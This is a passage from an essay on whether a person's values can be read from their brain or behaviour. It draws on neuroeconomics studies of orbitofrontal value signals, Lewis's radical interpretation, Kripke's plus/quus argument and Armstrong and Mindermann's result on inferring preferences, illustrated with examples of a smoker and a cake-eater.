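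This account works well for the afternoon cigarettes but badly for nearly everything difficult that people care about. Marta cares about quitting, though it will make her miserable for weeks. Sitting up all night with a feverish child is unpleasant too, but she would be offended if someone told her that she therefore didn't value it. Pointing out that she likes the thought of her daughter getting well doesn't solve the problem, because she cares about the child rather than the thought, like the mother who would die to save her son from the truck.

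### A common scale for choices

Economists care less about pleasure than about which option people choose. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex encode economic value*, looked for this kind of value, based on choices, in monkeys. They recorded from neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, while the animals chose between two juices in varying amounts.

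Experimenters can measure value from choices by varying the amounts offered. Suppose a monkey chooses one drop of grape juice over two drops of apple, chooses four drops of apple over one of grape, and picks each about half the time when offered one drop of grape or three of apple. A drop of grape is then worth three drops of apple to that monkey. A neuron that encodes value should respond equally to one drop of grape and three of apple, even though the taste and quantity differ.

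*Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) describes three groups of neurons in the experiment. Some encoded the value of one of the juices on offer, some the value of whichever juice the monkey chose, and some only which juice it chose. These variables explained the recordings better than many others the experimenters tried, such as the total value of the two offers or the difference between their values. The neurons' activity didn't depend on which side a juice appeared on or which way the monkey had to move its eyes to get it, so the value they encoded seemed to belong to the juice itself rather than to a movement.

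A later experiment found that neurons encoding the value of apple juice responded in the same way whether the alternative was grape juice or water. If each option's value doesn't depend on the alternatives, choices based on those values must be transitive. Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) gives the example of someone who prefers lobster to steak and steak to salmon, and so should prefer lobster to salmon. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai add that patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex violated transitivity more often than healthy people when choosing between foods.

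Brain imaging in humans shows a similar pattern. *The valuation system* (Bartra, McGuire and Kable, 2013) combined 206 studies using functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. In some regions, including the anterior insula, activity rose with value in some studies and fell with it in others. These regions may respond to how much is at stake, whether good or bad. In the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the lower middle of the forehead, and in part of the striatum, a structure deeper in the brain, activity mostly rose with value, both for money and for food and drink. Other studies have found value signals nearby for attractive faces and for imagined moral choices that trade the number of lives at risk against the chance of a rescue.

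Such a common scale would be convenient for anyone trying to extract values. It would show that when the colleague held out the packet, Marta valued a cigarette more than an afternoon without one. But the same method applied last month would have shown that she valued quitting more than £200. Both choices were hers, and the scale would not show which was the mistake.

One reason for the difference may be delay. Gill, Omidbeigi and colleagues (2025), in *Multiregional representations of intertemporal decision making in human single neurons*, studied nine patients who had electrodes in their brains for the treatment of epilepsy. The patients chose between $10 later and a smaller sum immediately. Researchers often describe such choices with the formula

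*V* = *A* / (1 + *kD*)

where *A* is the amount, *D* is the delay and *k* measures the person's impatience. If *k* is 0.05 per day, $10 in 30 days is worth 10 / 2.5 = $4 now, so the person would take $5 today. At the same rate, a benefit twenty years away keeps less than 0.3% of its value, which would make Marta's health at sixty almost worthless to her this afternoon.

Of the 50 orbitofrontal neurons in the study, 48 helped to predict whether the patient was about to take the immediate money. Predictions from a typical neuron were about 60% correct at its best moment, and predictions from the neurons together were 78% correct. If the two choices were equally common and the errors symmetrical, 78% accuracy would provide only about 0.24 bits of information about a one-bit choice. The 78% may also be too high, because the population analysis used neurons and time windows that had already predicted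 choices well. Neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus predicted choices nearly as well. The experiment extends the monkey results to people and to money, but it decodes an upcoming choice, which a person can make without consulting any stored value.

### Choosing without values

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that brains may often choose without calculating values. By "value" they mean a single number for an item's worth, on a scale that covers all goods. They accept that brains might calculate such numbers when needed, but doubt that brains normally choose this way. Someone who needs to get across town prefers a car to an orange without working out what either is worth.

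Many rules produce choices without such a number. Someone looking for a flat can compare rents first and consider size only if the rents are about equal. Rules like this can lead a person to pick A over B, B over C and C over A every time. No assignment of values fits that pattern, because *V*(A) would have to be greater than itself. The rules also generate signals that an experimenter might mistake for value. When a swarm of bees looks for a new home, a scout checks three or four of about twenty relevant features, judges them poorly and reports back. Her report correlates with the site's quality, but no bee has calculated that quality, and the swarm chooses a site through competition for followers.

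Their main alternative comes from reinforcement learning. In an actor-critic system, one part predicts how much reward to expect in a situation, and the other learns which action to take. An action becomes more likely if it turns out better than expected and less likely if it turns out worse. Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The system may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It then always gets the most juice possible, but its weights don't show that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

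Hayden and Niv cite an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues in which people seem to have learned in this way. Participants learned which of two options won more often, and separately which of two other options lost less often. They then chose between the worse option from the first pair and the better option from the second. They tended to choose the one that sometimes lost, apparently because it had been the right answer in its own pair, even though the other sometimes won and was therefore worth more.

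Correlation between firing and value is weak evidence against this view, because anything that influences choices, including attention and movement plans, will correlate with a value inferred from those choices. In the first reports of value neurons, the response to a reward was low when the alternative was better and high when the alternative was worse, which looks more like a comparison than a measure of the reward's own value. Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If neurons encode value on a true scale, two pictures that each promise 0.1 ml of juice should together cause the same response as one picture that promises 0.2 ml. As far as they knew, nobody had run this test.

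Defenders of value can reply that even if neurons encoded a real scale, their response to one reward would still depend on the others on offer. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai had argued ten years earlier that neurons can fire only so fast, so they adjust their range to the values currently available. Recordings from human patients suggest that both kinds of signal exist. In *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making*, patients stated in an auction how much snacks were worth to them. Activity at many sites rose with the stated value, while signals at other orbitofrontal sites depended on the value of earlier snacks.

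Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo (2026), in *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom*, ran a formal test, though not the one with two pictures. The axiom belongs to the same theory that lets economists build utility functions from choices. If an animal prefers A to B and B to C, there must be some probability *p* at which it is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble on the other two:

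*p* · A + (1 − *p*) · C ~ B

Two monkeys chose between a certain 0.4 ml of juice and a gamble that gave 0.6 ml with probability *p* and 0.05 ml otherwise. An animal that cared only about the average amount would be indifferent when *p* is about 0.64, and one that enjoyed gambling would accept a lower *p*. Each monkey had its own point of indifference. Neurons in the amygdala, a structure involved in emotion and learning, responded equally to different rewards when the monkey was indifferent between them. They did this even in a task that offered no choice, which is hard to explain if they only encoded plans for action. But the experiment only varied the amount and probability of juice, so it doesn't show that the brain values juice, friendship and health on a single scale.

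The function of the orbitofrontal signals is also unclear. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* cites electrical stimulation experiments showing that the values encoded there are causally linked to choices, and treats this as support for the whole idea of value. But Miller et al., in *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, found that switching the region off in rats at the moment of choice had no effect, while switching it off later in the task impaired learning. This may be a difference between species, since rats' orbitofrontal neurons don't combine amount and delay as monkeys' do. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, describe an emerging view that the region represents the structure of a task, which animals use to predict outcomes, including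 how valuable they will be.

The newer recordings make it likely that primate brains carry something like a value scale, at least for small rewards in tasks the animals have practised for months. They don't show that every choice depends on such a scale. If Marta smokes from habit, her brain may contain something like the actor's weights. Suppose she could smoke, chew gum or go for a walk with her afternoon coffee, and the weights for these are 1, 0 and 0. An investigator could use the weights to predict that she will smoke, but not to learn how much she prefers smoking to a walk, or whether she prefers it at all.

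### Principles a person endorses

In *Neural coding of human values is underpinned by brain areas*, Leszkowicz, Maio and colleagues (2021) examined something closer to what people usually mean by their values than juice and snacks. Participants in a scanner rated values as guiding principles in their lives. The researchers used a psychological classification that contrasts self-transcendence values, which concern the good of others and the environment, with self-enhancement values, which concern one's own benefit. It also contrasts openness to change with conservation.

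Activity in the ventromedial and dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, which lie along the middle of the brain behind the forehead, rose when people thought about self-transcendence values and fell when they thought about self-enhancement values. The researchers found no difference between openness to change and conservation values.

This is evidence that the brain processes two broad kinds of principle differently, but it falls far short of reading a principle out of a brain. The same regions are active when people think about themselves and about other people, so the difference may only reflect that helping others is a social topic. The scans showed no difference between openness and conservation. People distinguish novelty from tradition and disagree about which matters more, so the scans must be missing much of what they value.

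In such a study, Marta might rate caring for her family highly and enjoying herself lower. She would then count as valuing her daughter's welfare above her own pleasure, regardless of her afternoon cigarette. Many people would accept this as the best description of her so far. However, it depends more on her ratings than on her brain, and people give high ratings to some principles that have little effect on what they do. Marta's rating would be the same if she had never tried to quit smoking, but it would be much less convincing as evidence of her values.

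### Values as learned concepts

Sotala tries to connect principles with rewards. He suggests that human values are concepts that sum up situations in which a person has been rewarded, and that the person comes to value these concepts for their own sake. The brain marks a concept as valuable by attaching affect to it, a good or bad feeling that can vary with circumstances. For example, a street that someone enjoys walking along by day may feel threatening at night.

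To show how rewards could organise concepts, he points to a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned to play 49 Atari video games. Its internal representation of *Space Invaders* grouped screens by the scores they were likely to lead to rather than by how they looked.

One advantage of this definition is that it helps when the world changes. American law once gave landowners unlimited control of the air above their land. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court agreed. Sotala thinks this seemed reasonable because it took away little of what landowners had cared about, and a record of their preferences alone would not have shown that. The same problem arises if someone offers Marta an electronic cigarette. Her past choices don't show whether she wanted nicotine, ten minutes away from her desk or her colleague's company,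 but the concepts behind those choices might.

On Sotala's account, Marta values several things at once. Years of reward have attached good feelings to the idea of a break with a colleague. The idea of being there for her daughter also has good feelings attached, while the idea of lung cancer has terrible ones. Her late-afternoon craving, which she wants to satisfy but won't enjoy satisfying, would count for less or not at all.

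The weakness of treating values as concepts with affect attached is that feelings spread from one concept to another. Sotala mentions people who fear snakes, turn down trips to the zoo because of the snakes there, and then become anxious about any occasion when someone might invite them. On this view, avoiding invitations has become one of their values, even though they would be glad to lose it, as Brandt's man would be glad to lose his dread of dogs.

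Turner and Pope's shard theory, from 2022, describes values as many context-dependent influences rather than one set of feelings or numbers that covers every situation. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain contexts because it once led to reward in similar ones. A baby who tastes juice by chance becomes more likely to reach for juice when it is in view, and later learns to plan for juice that is out of sight. An adult has many shards, which the theory describes as competing and bargaining. Coffee and an open packet activate Marta's smoking shard, and the sound of her daughter coughing activates a different one. In the morning, when the second is stronger, she may throw away her lighter to make it harder to smoke when the first takes over. On this theory both are her values, and what she values most depends on her situation. This describes the struggle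 well, but a machine using it to decide what to do for her would get different answers at different times of day.

Byrnes divides the brain into two systems. The steering system, mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified circuits, such as those for hunger and pain. The learning system, which includes the cortex and striatum, starts with almost no content and learns from experience. Steering circuits reward or punish activity in the learning system, which gives thoughts what Byrnes calls valence, a quality that inclines a person to pursue or drop them.

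He uses this to explain why some desires feel like one's own and others don't. If the thought of smoking has positive valence for Marta but the thought of herself as a smoker has negative valence, she experiences the craving as something that happens to her. In posts from late 2025, he adds an innate drive he calls approval reward, which makes it pleasant to imagine the approval of people one admires. It lets Marta feel proud of resisting a cigarette when nobody is watching. If Byrnes is right, her wish to quit depends on rewards from innate circuits, just as the craving does, so an investigator could not separate her real values from her impulses by asking which ones come from innate drives.

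A more speculative idea, also from AI research, is that human values are mainly concepts people learn through language. On this view, the cortex represents "honesty" and "health" as part of a general model of the world, and their meaning comes largely from culture. These concepts are only loosely linked to innate drives, and they influence behaviour when someone stops to think and plan. Marta would then value health and being a good mother, but her craving would count as a habit left behind by simpler learning rather than a value.

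This view comes closest to how Marta would describe herself, and it explains how people can value things that never rewarded them, such as the survival of a rainforest they will not visit. But a brain also stores concepts that its owner understands without valuing. Marta knows what chastity is and could explain why some people prize it, though she doesn't. So something besides the concept must distinguish the values she holds. The obvious candidates are feelings, choices and rewards, but they have the same problems here as they did on their own.

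### The wish not to want

Sotala cites the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's example of an addict who desires a drug and also desires not to desire it. The second desire resembles what Lewis called valuing. If such desires determine what a person values, then Marta values being free of cigarettes, whatever she craved or did this afternoon. Most people who know her would probably agree.

They might not agree in another case with the same structure. A man who grew up in a strict religious community is attracted to men and wishes he were not. A scan could find the attraction and the wish arranged just as they are in Marta's brain. Many people would say that his wish, unlike his attraction, came from other people, and that he would be better off without it. Anyone who supports Marta's wish to change but not the man's needs a reason besides the wish's place in the brain, such as a prediction that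 she will later be glad she quit and he will later be glad he stopped trying to change.

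## Do all the physical facts about a brain settle what its owner values?

A better scan might reveal a difference between Marta's wish to be free of cigarettes and the religious man's wish to be free of his attraction to men. If an investigator knew every physical fact about both brains, they might be able to work out what each person wants, or they might still need a premise that isn't a physical fact.

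### Getting to know Karl

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, asks this question about a man called Karl. Lewis supposes that we know every physical fact about Karl, including the masses and charges of his particles, his history, and how he would react if things were different, but nothing about his mind. The task is to work out from these physical facts, which Lewis calls P, what Karl believes and desires, expressed both in our language and in his, and what his sentences mean.

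He isn't asking how anyone could do this in practice. He assumes that P determines Karl's mind as far as anything does, so two Karls with the same physics could not differ in what they want, and he asks how it does so. (If externalists are right, "the same physics" has to cover Karl's surroundings too.) His answer is that P determines the rest by way of six constraints:

- Charity: Karl believes what he ought to believe and desires what he ought to desire, in our opinion.
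- Rationalization: his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for the way he moves his body.
- Truthfulness: he and his fellow speakers try to speak truly and expect it of each other. For example, he wants to avoid shouting his word for "lion" when there is no lion.
- Generativity: the meanings of his sentences follow from a finite and fairly simple set of rules.
- Manifestation: what he is disposed to say normally shows what he believes.
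- Triangle: his beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

Lewis calls these platitudes of common sense. He thinks they define belief and desire, so whatever system of attitudes fits them well enough is Karl's.

Rationalization alone would leave far too many possibilities. If Karl raises his arm, he may want to vote and believe that this is how to do it, or he may want to frighten off a wasp and believe that wasps fear raised arms. Charity helps to exclude strange beliefs and desires. In its crude form it makes Karl's desires match ours, but Lewis prefers a version that allows for differences in what people have learned. There should be some set of basic values *v* that turns our beliefs into roughly our desires and Karl's beliefs into roughly his:

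*v*(our beliefs) ≈ our desires

*v*(Karl's beliefs) ≈ Karl's desires

The match is only approximate because training can change basic values too. Karl may have learned to like raw eel.

An investigator who assumes that Karl shares our basic values will find it hard to discover that he doesn't. The investigator may interpret a man who enjoys cruelty as having ordinary values and odd beliefs. Lewis anticipates the complaint that what Karl ought to desire is only our opinion, and asks whether we should go by an opinion we don't hold. This is a fair answer, but in giving it Lewis concedes that the interpreter adds something that is not in P.

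### Other kinds of charity

Lewis took the principle of charity from Donald Davidson, the source of the beaver example. Davidson starts with the sentences a speaker holds true and works out the speaker's beliefs and meanings together. Lewis prefers to derive attitudes from the physical facts first and leave language until later, because he thinks Davidson relies too much on what people say and too little on what they do. (June Ku's procedure for extracting values from a brain model also uses charity.)

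In *Radical interpretation and epistemology* (1986), Colin McGinn denies that interpreters must be charitable by taking most of a person's beliefs to be true. He argues that this requirement would, absurdly, prevent anyone from even raising the sceptical worry that most of our beliefs about the external world are false. Interpreters of desires have a similar reason to be cautious about charity, since it seems possible for someone to want mostly bad things.

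In Daniel Dennett's version, the intentional stance, we predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent that acts on the beliefs it ought to have in its situation and the desires it ought to have given its needs. If this works reliably, Dennett thinks there is no further question about whether the thing really has those beliefs and desires. He bases charity about desires on the creature's own needs, whereas Lewis bases it on the interpreter's values. This makes a bat easier to interpret, but it is less useful for someone like Marta, whose conflicting desires all belong to a creature with one set of needs.

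These philosophers also disagree about whether there is a single correct interpretation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes a tradition, going back to W. V. Quine, that holds there never is. Davidson thought this was usually harmless, and compared rival interpretations to temperatures in Fahrenheit and Celsius. Lewis allows for indeterminacy when no interpretation fits all the constraints, and gives the confused desires of a compulsive thief as a possible example. But he refuses to believe that two interpretations could both fit perfectly and still differ about what Karl wants. If someone proved that they could, he says, it would only show that we hadn't yet found all the constraints.

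That attitude may be sensible for a philosopher still looking for constraints, but it means Lewis has not shown that the six he lists are enough. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* goes further and objects that, on one reading, any behaviour would trivially confirm Charity and Rationalization.

### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) raises a deeper doubt, about whether any fact in a person's head determines what they mean or want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains his argument. Someone who has never dealt with numbers as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant a different function, quus:

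*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if both numbers are below 57

*x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise

If so, the person should answer 5 to keep using the word as before. Every sum they have ever done fits both functions. The sceptic doesn't question their memory, and lets them cite any fact about their past mind or behaviour to show they meant plus.

Citing a learned instruction, such as "count the two heaps together", doesn't answer the sceptic, who can reinterpret "count" in the same way as "plus". Nor does it help to say that the person was always disposed to answer 125. People have no disposition to add numbers too long to take in, so the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from plus only for those. People are also disposed to make mistakes. The teaching handout *Rule Following* adds that if a person's dispositions determined which rule they were following, they could never break it.

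Saying that the brain contains an adding machine, like the first of Yudkowsky's two calculators, doesn't answer Kripke's sceptic. If a calculator shows 6 for 2 + 3, the sceptic would ask what makes it a faulty adder rather than a working device of some other kind. We can ask a calculator's manufacturer what it was meant to compute, but nobody designed the brain.

A similar doubt applies to values. Yancy, who wanted to divide the pie into equal thirds, has probably never shared anything among 57 people. Perhaps he has always wanted groups of fewer than 57 to share equally and the oldest person in any group of 57 or more to take everything. No one would believe this, but a machine applying Yancy's values to a whole country would need some reason to reject it. Reiland's survey treats Kripke's challenge as primarily about the meanings of words, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows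 Paul Boghossian in holding that the argument works equally well against the contents of thoughts, including desires.

The obvious reply is that plus is simpler than quus. Kripke objects that we can use simplicity to choose between two hypotheses about a fact, but not to say what the fact is. But if Lewis is right about how belief and desire are defined, the fact that Yancy wants equal shares might consist in this being the simplest interpretation that fits everything about him. Lewis later argued that correct interpretations favour natural properties over gerrymandered ones. On that view, the physical facts determine what Yancy wants only together with a rule for choosing between interpretations. Kripke's argument shows that we need such a rule, but not that no rule could be correct.

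### Does a rock have cravings?

A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. Many philosophers and computer scientists think that having a mind means implementing the right automaton. Putnam, who invented Twin Earth, argued in 1988 that they are wrong because every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton.

*Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) goes through the proof. Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07, and call its condition during each of the seven minutes *s*₁ to *s*₇. These conditions all differ because outside radiation keeps changing the rock slightly. Now take an automaton that alternates between states A and B. Let A stand for "*s*₁ or *s*₃ or *s*₅ or *s*₇" and B for "*s*₂ or *s*₄ or *s*₆". The rock then goes through ABABABA, just as the automaton does. If A were "craves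 a cigarette" and B were "lights one", we would have as much reason to attribute the craving to the rock as to Marta.

Chalmers replies that a system implements an automaton only if it would also make the right transitions in circumstances that didn't occur. Whenever it is in a state that counts as A, it must move to one that counts as B, however it got there. Nothing in Putnam's construction ensures that B would still have followed if someone had kicked the rock at 12:03. The rock would also need states corresponding to any that the automaton has but didn't enter during those seven minutes, and these would have to lead to the right successors.

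Chalmers shows that this reply needs some repair. Suppose an object contains a reliable clock and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it. With the dial at 1, the clock's successive states can stand for one run of any automaton that takes no input. If that run leaves out some of the automaton's states, the clock's states with the dial at 2 can stand for a run that starts from one of them, and so on. Every transition is now reliable, so the object implements every such automaton. Chalmers therefore turns to automata with more structure. The blog post *Causal Topology* (2019) explains that in a combinatorial-state automaton, inputs, outputs and states all have several components. To implement one, a physical system has to match these components and how they affect one another, which few systems would do by accident.

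*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) defends a weaker claim than Putnam's, namely that over a limited time every open system goes through the same sequence of states as any given automaton. Chalmers seems right that this is not enough, at least for desires. If Marta wants a cigarette and the nearest shop is closed, she will try another one, whereas a rock that went through the same sequence of states would not adjust in this way.

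Even if we exclude the rock, the brain still has more than one correct description. Shagrir discusses systems that implement several automata at once in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*. Suppose a component has two inputs and one output, each of which can be low, medium or high. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. If we count only "high" as 1, the component computes AND, because its output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If we count "medium" as 1 too, it computes OR. Both descriptions are correct for every input the component could receive, including inputs it never actually gets. An engineer who knew all about the component's voltages could not say which function it really computes without knowing what other parts of the machine do with the output.

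### Planners and rewards

The argument that bears most directly on extracting values comes from AI research. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who tries to work out what a person wants from what they do. They divide the person into two parts:

- A reward function *R* gives each act in each situation a number between −1 and 1.
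- A planner *p* turns a reward function into behaviour. It contains all the person's rationality, biases and mistakes.

Together these produce a policy π, which specifies what the person would do in every possible situation:

*p*(*R*) = π

The observer knows π perfectly, so watching the person for longer would add nothing. The observer must infer *p* and *R* from π.

For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and output the policy regardless. Behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward function unless we assume something about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's point that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without extra assumptions.

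Suppose Ruth eats cake every evening and says she prefers salad. A friend might think she does prefer salad but can't resist cake when it is in the house. On this account, *R* might give salad 0.6 and cake 0.2, while her planner adds 0.5 to any sweet food within reach and then chooses the highest total, so cake wins with 0.7. Someone less sympathetic might say that Ruth prefers cake, wants people to think she eats healthily, and pursues both aims rationally.

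Three stranger accounts fit her behaviour just as well. In the first, *R* gives 1 to whatever Ruth does in any situation and 0 to everything else, and her planner always picks the act with the highest immediate reward. In the second, *R* gives 0 to everything, and the planner carries out her policy regardless of reward. In the third, *R* gives −1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and the planner always picks the act with the *lowest* immediate reward. The table shows what a machine would do if it accepted each account and tried to give Ruth as much reward as possible.

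| Account | What Ruth wants | How she plans | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation | Salad more than cake | Sensibly, except near sweet food | Keeps cake out of the house |
| Saving face | Cake, and a healthy reputation | Rationally | Buys cake discreetly |
| Perfect rationality | Whatever she does | Picks the highest reward | Nothing, since she already gets the maximum |
| Indifference | Nothing | Follows her policy regardless | Anything |
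| Reversal | Anything except what she does | Picks the lowest reward | Stops her acting as she would |

Ruth's statement that she prefers salad doesn't settle the matter, because saying it is part of her policy too. The account that treats her as perfectly rational assigns a reward of 1 to saying it. This account also rules out manipulation. If an advertiser tricked Ruth into buying a cake she would regret, buying it would still count as what she wanted.

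Hedging between the accounts helps a machine only so much. Suppose salad is worth 1 to Ruth and cake −1, or the reverse, and the machine has no idea which. If it serves the wrong one, she gets −1 when she could have had 1, a loss of 2. If it tosses a coin, she gets 0 on average, so her expected loss is 1 whichever she prefers. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a more general theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever the machine does, there is some possible reward function for which the expected loss is at least half as large as it could possibly have been.

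### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Scientists face a similar problem whenever several theories fit the data, and they usually prefer the simplest. But Armstrong and Mindermann show that the accounts of indifference and reversal are, in one precise sense, among the simplest, even though most readers will find them too contrived to take seriously.

They measure complexity by shortest-program length, *K*. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function that fit Ruth can get her policy by applying one to the other, which needs only a short extra instruction. So for every pair that fits,

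*K*(π) ≤ *K*(*p*, *R*) + *c*₁

where *c*₁ is small. Conversely, anyone who has her policy can construct the indifferent planner by adding "ignore the reward and do this". If *p*_π is that planner, then

*K*(*p*_π, 0) ≤ *K*(π) + *c*₂

*K*(*p*_π, 0) is therefore at most *c*₁ + *c*₂ greater than the complexity of the simplest pair that fits. If a description of Ruth's behaviour takes a billion bits, the extra instructions might take a few hundred. The accounts of perfect rationality and reversal are nearly as simple, for the same reason.

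Banning these three accounts would not solve the problem, because any sensible account also has a mirror image. We can reverse every number in the temptation account, so that salad gets −0.6 and cake −0.2, and have the planner reverse the signs again before proceeding as it did originally. Cake still ends up with 0.7 and salad with 0.6, so Ruth still eats cake. The new account is only slightly longer than the old one, but a machine built to maximise the new rewards would choose the opposite of what she wants in every part of her life.

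These proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language, in which instructions such as "reverse the sign" are short. There is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language, and one could invent a language that represents the temptation account by a single digit. The proofs also don't show that the temptation account is more complex than the three strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that it is. They argue that a realistic account has to contain a lot of information about exactly how biased a person is. For example, in one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument for the other side.

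The conjecture is the weakest part of their case. The realistic account may be long, but if Ruth's brain works by weighing wants and sometimes giving in to temptation, that account may also be the shortest way to generate her behaviour. The indifferent planner would then need all of that machinery to reproduce her policy, and would be slightly longer than the realistic account. Critics add that the same argument would apply to physics, where a physicist could put everything that ever happens into the initial conditions and have no laws, yet nobody concludes that simplicity is useless for discovering laws.

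Even a slight difference in length could matter. A standard form of Occam's razor halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit, so ten extra bits would make the mirror image about a thousand times less likely. But which is shorter depends on the language. Many engineers describe a controller as minimising a cost, while others would describe the same controller as maximising a reward, and neither description is noticeably simpler. A machine might therefore mistake Ruth's costs for her rewards. Physicists don't face this problem, because they want to predict events and both descriptions predict the same ones, but someone who wants to help Ruth has to know which sign means "good".

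### Looking inside

So far the observer has known only what Ruth does, but a perfect brain scan would also show how she does it. In a comment on an essay by Armstrong, Steven Byrnes asked whether a perfect model of the human brain would help. He guessed that Armstrong would say no, unless one also had a function that could derive the person's beliefs, preferences and biases from a snapshot of the model.

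Armstrong replied later in 2020 by distinguishing three kinds of knowledge. Black-box knowledge covers what an agent would do in any situation. White-box knowledge also covers the agent's internal algorithm. Structured white-box knowledge adds labels for which parts of the algorithm are the beliefs, which are the preferences and which select actions. A perfect scan provides white-box knowledge but not the labels.

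In a talk that July, Armstrong illustrated this with a diagram of a simple agent. Observations feed into knowledge and can also change preferences, and knowledge and preferences together produce an action. If someone erased the labels, he said, an observer could swap "knowledge" and "preferences", since both boxes have the same kinds of connection. The boxes also contain smaller pieces of algorithm, so the observer could redraw the boundaries and call a tiny sliver "preferences" and nearly everything else "knowledge". Even the edge of the agent is uncertain, because drivers often say they can feel the wheels of the car.

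A brain's inner workings do sometimes seem to reveal what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand. Her opponent, Bob, can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens, but he has been betting confidently. Alice can call, which gives the money to whoever has the better hand, or fold and let Bob win. She calls. She may want money and think from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and think from his confidence that he has the better hand. The reward functions for these two motives are exact opposites in this situation.

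If we could read Alice's program, we might find that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when this is above one half. That would suggest she wants money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is *below* one half, she wants Bob. But this works only if the variable named "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning. A brain's variables aren't labelled, so a scan would show a quantity crossing a threshold, and we would have to work out what the quantity represented.

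### How much the structure of the brain can settle

After the talk, the AI researcher Daniel Filan suggested that something in the head must do more than affect decisions to count as a preference. Armstrong agreed that we need a richer notion of preference. He said his diagram already excluded many possibilities, but not nearly enough.

Chalmers's requirement about counterfactuals is a good way to enrich the notion. Suppose that silencing a group of Ruth's neurons would stop her eating cake. If the neurons represented her *belief* that there was cake in the fridge, silencing them should also stop her offering it to a guest or throwing it out when it went stale. If they represented her *desire* for cake, she should still be able to do both. A complete causal model should usually tell beliefs from desires, because each belief can combine with many desires and vice versa. Such a model would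 also count against the indifferent planner, because Ruth's brain has states that change what she does in the way desires would. The reversal account fails for a different reason. Part of what we mean by wanting something is that it tends to make us pursue it, as Lewis's Rationalization principle requires, so a system that always minimised its "desires" would not have desires in the ordinary sense.

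This rules out the strangest accounts, but it doesn't so easily decide between temptation and saving face. Ruth's brain may contain one process that pushes her towards cake and another that pushes her towards salad, both of which respond to circumstances as desires should. The causal model would show how strong each process is and when each one determines her choice, but not whether the push towards cake reflects something she values or a fault in how she pursues salad.

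Simplicity becomes more useful if the description has to match the brain's mechanism as well as its behaviour. When ice hockey teams change ends after the first period, a description that lists the players' movements has to start again, while one that says each team is trying to score in the other's net needs only one correction. The shortest description of a system can therefore include its goals. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the strange accounts, but they don't consider descriptions that must also match the brain's parts. That requirement would probably exclude an enormous list of rewards for everything Ruth might ever do, since her brain contains no such list. But the best description could still have forty parts, several of which affect what she eats, and we couldn't tell from its shortness which parts a machine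 should serve and which it should help her overcome.

### What people already assume about each other

People make such judgements about their friends every day, and often agree. Since the same mathematical limits apply to humans, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions that we don't learn from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which rewards are likely and what counts as rational behaviour. Lewis's Charity and Rationalization principles play the same role. The two accounts are therefore compatible, since Lewis thinks the physical facts determine Karl's desires given the right constraints, and Armstrong and Mindermann show that the facts about behaviour determine little without such constraints.

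People who agree on every fact about Ruth's brain could still disagree about what she values because of a single assumption. Her friends might assume that what she chooses in the morning, when she isn't hungry, is a better guide to her values than what she does with a cake in front of her. If she buys salad every morning, this favours the temptation account. An economist who assumes that acts reveal preferences better than words will favour the other account, although Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people who fail at something they could have achieved did not necessarily want to fail.

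Armstrong hopes that fairly few assumptions will let a machine use the whole psychological literature, which already describes many biases. He guesses that the first 2% of the work may be the hardest. He also points out that programmers bring in their own values without noticing. When a clickbait filter removes something that "obviously" isn't clickbait, they treat this as a bug and fix it. The result seems objective only because most people would have done the same.

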